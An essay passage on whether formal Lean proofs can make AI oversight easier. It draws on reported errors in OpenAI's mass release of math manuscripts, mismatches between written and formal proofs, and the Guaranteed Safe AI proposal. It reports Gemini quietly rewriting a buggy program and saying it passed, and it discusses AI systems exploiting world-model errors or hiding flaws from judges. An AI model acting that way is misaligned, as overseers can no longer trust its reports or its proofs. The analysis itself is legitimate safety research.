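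Reading the manuscripts takes much longer. Leike gave a figure of 12 hours for reviewing a machine learning paper. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take 8,664 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work, and research mathematics usually takes longer to referee. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming.

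A kernel could have done much of this checking, but only 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%) had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository for a higher share, about 42% of the main results. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results, so the two figures probably describe nearly the same set of proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about half the results were published without full verification.

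OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three were probably among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. If Lean had checked their main theorems, those theorems would still hold despite a sign error in the text, and OpenAI could have corrected the text instead of withdrawing the manuscripts.

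OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation. Some of these manuscripts could easily have had Lean proofs and still needed revision, because a kernel doesn't check citations or the written version of an argument. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

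The seventeen manuscripts, 2.4% of the 722, are only the ones that somebody caught in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, who later rechecked the Riemann hypothesis proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He was mainly worried about the results that had not been formalized, which were the majority. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

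OpenAI had met a higher standard in August, when it published ten results on old problems in a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI's staff helped with the manuscripts and the formalization, and that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of both. Two months later, with far more results to publish, OpenAI released many before their proofs had been formalized. The judges could not require Lean proofs. Mathematicians could decline to read a manuscript, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from announcing it.

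Because proofs are missing, it also matters how OpenAI chose what to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI released the results it judged significant enough. As in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, an unreliable judge choosing from thousands of attempts may mostly pick results it has misjudged. Readers of a Lean proof don't need to know how many attempts preceded it, but for the other manuscripts the failures are useful evidence. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but withheld the prompts and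 the model's name.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes further claims made on October 26, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that any method for solving a certain standard logic puzzle needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. If the disproof holds up, the gap between finding a solution and checking one is narrower than most computer scientists thought, though P could still differ from NP.

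Another was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists" in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. A complete Lean proof would save the committee from reading most of those pages, but its members would still need rare expertise to judge whether the formal statement captures what it means for a quantum field theory to exist.

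### A written proof and a Lean proof that differ

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, it is natural to assume that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this can be wrong, starting with an example from school algebra. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a proof that factors x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked to write the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The model worked out the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. The original claim is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted checked is still wrong.

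OpenAI's repository describes its Lean code as a formalization of the results in its Navier–Stokes paper, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. The paper states a lemma that controls m derivatives of a certain solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs bound the solution by adding up contributions from pairs of whole numbers, which represent frequencies. The contribution of a pair of size r shrinks like 1/r³ in the paper and like 1/r⁴ in Lean. The number of pairs of size about r grows in proportion to r, so both sums are finite, but the faster shrinkage requires a smoother input. A bound on the fluid's pressure differs more, in both its statement and its proof.

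The theorem may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct, and Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, no kernel has checked the argument that mathematicians are studying in the paper.

They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, because resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose can be arbitrarily hard. This result concerns the worst case, and a judge can send back an unclear passage instead of resolving its ambiguities. But the practical finding is a problem for oversight. If an AI system explains in English why a plan is safe and attaches a formal proof, a person may be convinced by an argument in the explanation that isn't in the proof.

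A kernel also can't judge whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the problems in its August release had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One of them was the soficity problem, which concerns infinite groups. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two earlier papers showed people had not reached a stalemate. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in their paper, but he objected to the company's publicity. Someone who knows the literature has to settle such questions.

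### What mathematicians miss in a checked proof

Kevin Buzzard is an enthusiast for formal proof, but he wrote on Xena that, mathematically, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "tells us essentially nothing". Number theorists already believed the theorem, and he found no new ideas in the formal proof. His own project has promised its funder that it will also add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's library and write an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document, since the company will probably feel that its job is done.

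A Lean proof of a new result tells mathematicians more, because they didn't already know the result was true. But it may still not help them understand why it is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have sent it "straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, but that Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other authors.

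In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes claims that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to know something by trying to refute it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a line that meets the circle in three points will fail and see why the claim is true. Friedman thinks that Lean mechanizes this sceptical attitude, but that a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own doubts.

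The comparison with authority is a little unfair to proof checkers. De Bruijn's point was that someone who doubts the verdict can write their own checker, whereas there is nothing to recheck in an authority's word. But few people will ever write one. Most will believe a theorem because they read that other people ran the checkers, so they will depend on a social process, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said they would.

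Understanding how a program works helps with the oversight of AI because it often lets people notice that a requirement is missing. Nobody had written a theorem about lean-zip's archive reader, for instance, and a programmer who understood that code might well have asked what happens if the recorded file size is absurd. Someone who wants to know whether a program can leak a password needs a correct answer, not an enlightening proof, but someone who reads only a statement and a verdict has fewer chances to notice what the statement omits. An overseer who stops reading the work therefore has to put more effort into testing the specification.

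### Letting people judge only the question

The optimistic proposal keeps this division of labor, and Miranda (2026) applies the idea to oversight. *Asking the Right Question* begins with a conversation in his lab about whether AI assistants improve research. One colleague worried that models write faster than people can read, so people skim the output, trust it and move on. Another had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why.

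Miranda answers that this makes oversight look hopeless because it treats checking as one person reading everything. He describes having a kernel check the proof as "shrinking what humans have to oversee". After OpenAI reported in May that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, he added that expert review wouldn't keep up as AI-written arguments go beyond what people can produce.

He admits that a shallow reading of the formal statement is as dangerous as a shallow reading of anything else, and he doubts that people can delegate the decision about what they want.

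His boldest claim is that most of what people care about can be written in mathematics, even love. Perhaps it can, but oversight also requires that a person be able to recognize the correct formal description. Suppose an AI system offers two fifty-page definitions of a good friendship, one of which is subtly wrong. Both may be valid mathematics, and the person choosing between them is in the position Wentworth described with his fridge.

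Miranda also suggests that Gödel's theorem may not matter if reality is continuous, since the theorem concerns discrete systems. This idea has some support, because Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every elementary statement about the addition, multiplication and order of real numbers. But an overseer of AI has to reason about programs, and the halting problem applies to any theory that can describe all programs, even if the physical world is continuous. This limit isn't the main obstacle to the proposal, since an overseer can refuse work that comes without a proof.

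### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed a more detailed plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in a million.

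A small example shows how the components fit together. Suppose an AI system writes a controller for a water tank that holds 10 units. Each minute, the controller adds 2 units if the level is at most 9 and otherwise adds nothing, while people draw some amount d. In Lean, one can prove that the tank never overflows:

```
def pump (h : Int) : Int := if h ≤ 9 then 2 else 0

theorem no_overflow (h d : Int) (start : h ≤ 10) (demand : 1 ≤ d) :
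    h + pump h - d ≤ 10 := by
  unfold pump; split <;> omega
```

If the level h is at most 9, it can rise to at most 9 + 2 − 1 = 10. If it is 10, the pump is off and the level falls. Each minute therefore ends with a level that satisfies the theorem's assumption for the next minute, so by induction the tank never overflows. The specification is the inequality at the end of the statement. The world model is the formula for the new level and the assumption that people draw at least 1 unit every minute.

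One night, nobody uses any water. The level is 9, the pump adds 2, and the tank overflows. The theorem is still true, because it covers only minutes in which people draw water. The specification is also weak, because a controller that never pumps satisfies it but leaves the town dry. The kernel can't detect either problem, but for a water tank, anyone can find both in a minute or two of thought. Guaranteed safe AI rests on the hope that people can find such problems in systems that matter more, with enough time and help.

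Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the two components that people have to judge. The chance of harm is at most

P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters) + P(the specification overlooks the harm) + P(harm despite a correct model and specification)

Nobody knows how to estimate the first two terms well, but suppose for illustration that they are 1% each and that the proof limits the last term to one in a million. The total is then at most 2.0001%, and improving the proof's bound a thousandfold would still leave it at about 2%. By this measure, better provers make guarantees easier to obtain but not much stronger.

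The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a related program, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. The program, which Dalrymple led, focused on engineered systems such as electricity grids. Its central idea is a gatekeeper that would let an AI system act only if the action was proved safe relative to the world model.

Since 2024, the most visible progress relevant to this plan has been in finding proofs. Agents have formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and written lean-zip along with proofs about it. This weakens the objection, reasonable when the plan appeared, that nobody would have the patience to write the proofs. Progress on specifications has been more mixed, as the many errors in CLEVER suggest. The best-tested guarantees are still for software such as seL4 and CompCert, which operates in much simpler surroundings than an AI system that deals with people.

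### Objections from people who write proofs

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who build formal tools and want the approach to succeed. They complain that enthusiasts treat formal code as immune to sloppiness. When they asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake, Gemini quietly rewrote the program without the mistake and reported that it passed. A prover can similarly replace complicated code with simpler code and prove that the simpler code is correct. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the complicated code the user asked about is correct.

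These critics also point to a problem with world models that better provers can't solve. Someone verifying a controller for a nuclear reactor has to decide how much of its surroundings to describe. The proof could cover just the program, or also the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. Each addition removes an assumption but lengthens the statement to be proved. At some point, reviewing the description of the world becomes as hard as reviewing the code would have been, so the proof no longer saves the overseer work.

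Sometimes the overseer can leave details open, since a proof that holds however the temperature fluctuates doesn't need a model of the temperature. But many systems, like the water tank, are safe only if their surroundings behave in particular ways, and somebody has to state those ways correctly. Even experts on memory chips once assumed that reading one row of memory doesn't affect neighboring rows, until the Rowhammer attack showed that reading a row often enough can flip bits in them. Every checker would have accepted a proof based on that false assumption.

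Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects more broadly to proving things about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. He thinks the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, depend on human bodies and societies that are far too complex to model precisely enough. A proof can show that a DNA synthesizer's software refuses every sequence on a list, but it can't settle the biological question of whether a new sequence would harm people. He also doubts that proofs about machines would remain useful without continual inspection, because someone can physically alter a machine.

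Proponents can answer that engineers don't need exact predictions. A bridge designer works with upper limits on traffic and wind and adds a margin. A conservative world model could likewise allow for everything that might plausibly happen, and the gatekeeper could refuse any action that isn't safe in all those cases. The gatekeeper could also monitor for signs that the model is wrong. For example, a flow meter on the water tank could shut off the pump whenever demand falls below 1. The proof would then rely on the meter working and the pump shutting off fast enough, which is safer than relying on people's habits.

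This works well for grids and water tanks, but less well for an AI system whose job is to persuade, advise or do open-ended research, because a model that allows for every plausible human reaction would rule out nearly every useful action. Also, unlike wind acting on a bridge, an AI system that searches for plans its model classifies as safe will tend to find the places where the model is wrong. A margin that is generous for ordinary operation may be too small under that kind of search.

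So Dickson's objection seems right about guarantees for AI systems in general but too pessimistic about narrow guarantees. Many dangerous acts pass through software, where formal models are much better. A proof that an AI agent's code can't reach the network doesn't require a theory of society, and it rules out a good deal of harm.

### What would change people's minds

Much of the disagreement is about whether harm can be specified. Optimists can avoid defining everything that people value by using a rule that is stricter than necessary but easy to read, such as "this program never sends data to another computer". Sceptics reply that the most valuable AI systems will need to send data, so the rule must separate harmful messages from harmless ones, and nobody knows how to write such a rule.

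A contest could test this. One team would write readable specifications for a real task that involves other people, such as handling a company's email. Another would search for behavior that meets the specifications but that an independent panel considers harmful. If each repair exposed another hole, optimists should expect to use the method only for narrow systems. If the specifications stabilized after a few rounds, were short enough for one person to read, and didn't make the AI system useless, sceptics would have to concede a lot.

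People also disagree about whether a world model can be checked. A year of accurate predictions about an electricity grid would be encouraging but not enough, because ordinary operation might never reach the conditions where the model fails. A better test would be to have an AI system search for actions that the model predicts are safe, then try them on a detailed simulator or isolated equipment. Sceptics should become less worried if the model's error rate stayed low as the search covered more actions. If errors accumulated among the actions the system tended to choose, a proof relative to that model would give little assurance.

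Oversight depends most on whether a weaker judge can assess the specification and the model at all. If only the AI system being overseen understands them, a proof just replaces the problem of checking the system's work with that of checking the specification and model. Current evidence is mixed. AI audits caught mistakes in the *Annals* statements that experts had missed, but Herald's automated judge did badly once the translator could keep trying. One Lean user writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are random rather than chosen to deceive. This is sensible for short statements, but a sizable world model would take a person too long to write alone.

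A more direct test would have a strong AI system hide flaws in specifications and world models, then measure how often less capable judges find them, with and without help from other AI systems. The same judges should assess ordinary reports on the same plans, since the case for requiring proofs depends on the judges doing better with the formal version. If they did much better, and kept doing better as the system hiding the flaws improved, the capability reading would have support well beyond mathematics. If they did no better, a formal proof would mainly make them more confident in judgments that were as likely to be wrong as before.

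OpenAI's October release already makes an easier study possible. The same model produced hundreds of manuscripts, some with Lean proofs and some without. Mathematicians could randomly sample each kind and count how often the main theorem is false or the formal statement differs from the paper's claim. They would have to compare papers from the same fields, because some kinds of mathematics are much easier to formalize than others. The difference in error rates would show what a Lean proof adds when the author is an AI system and nobody has time to read everything.
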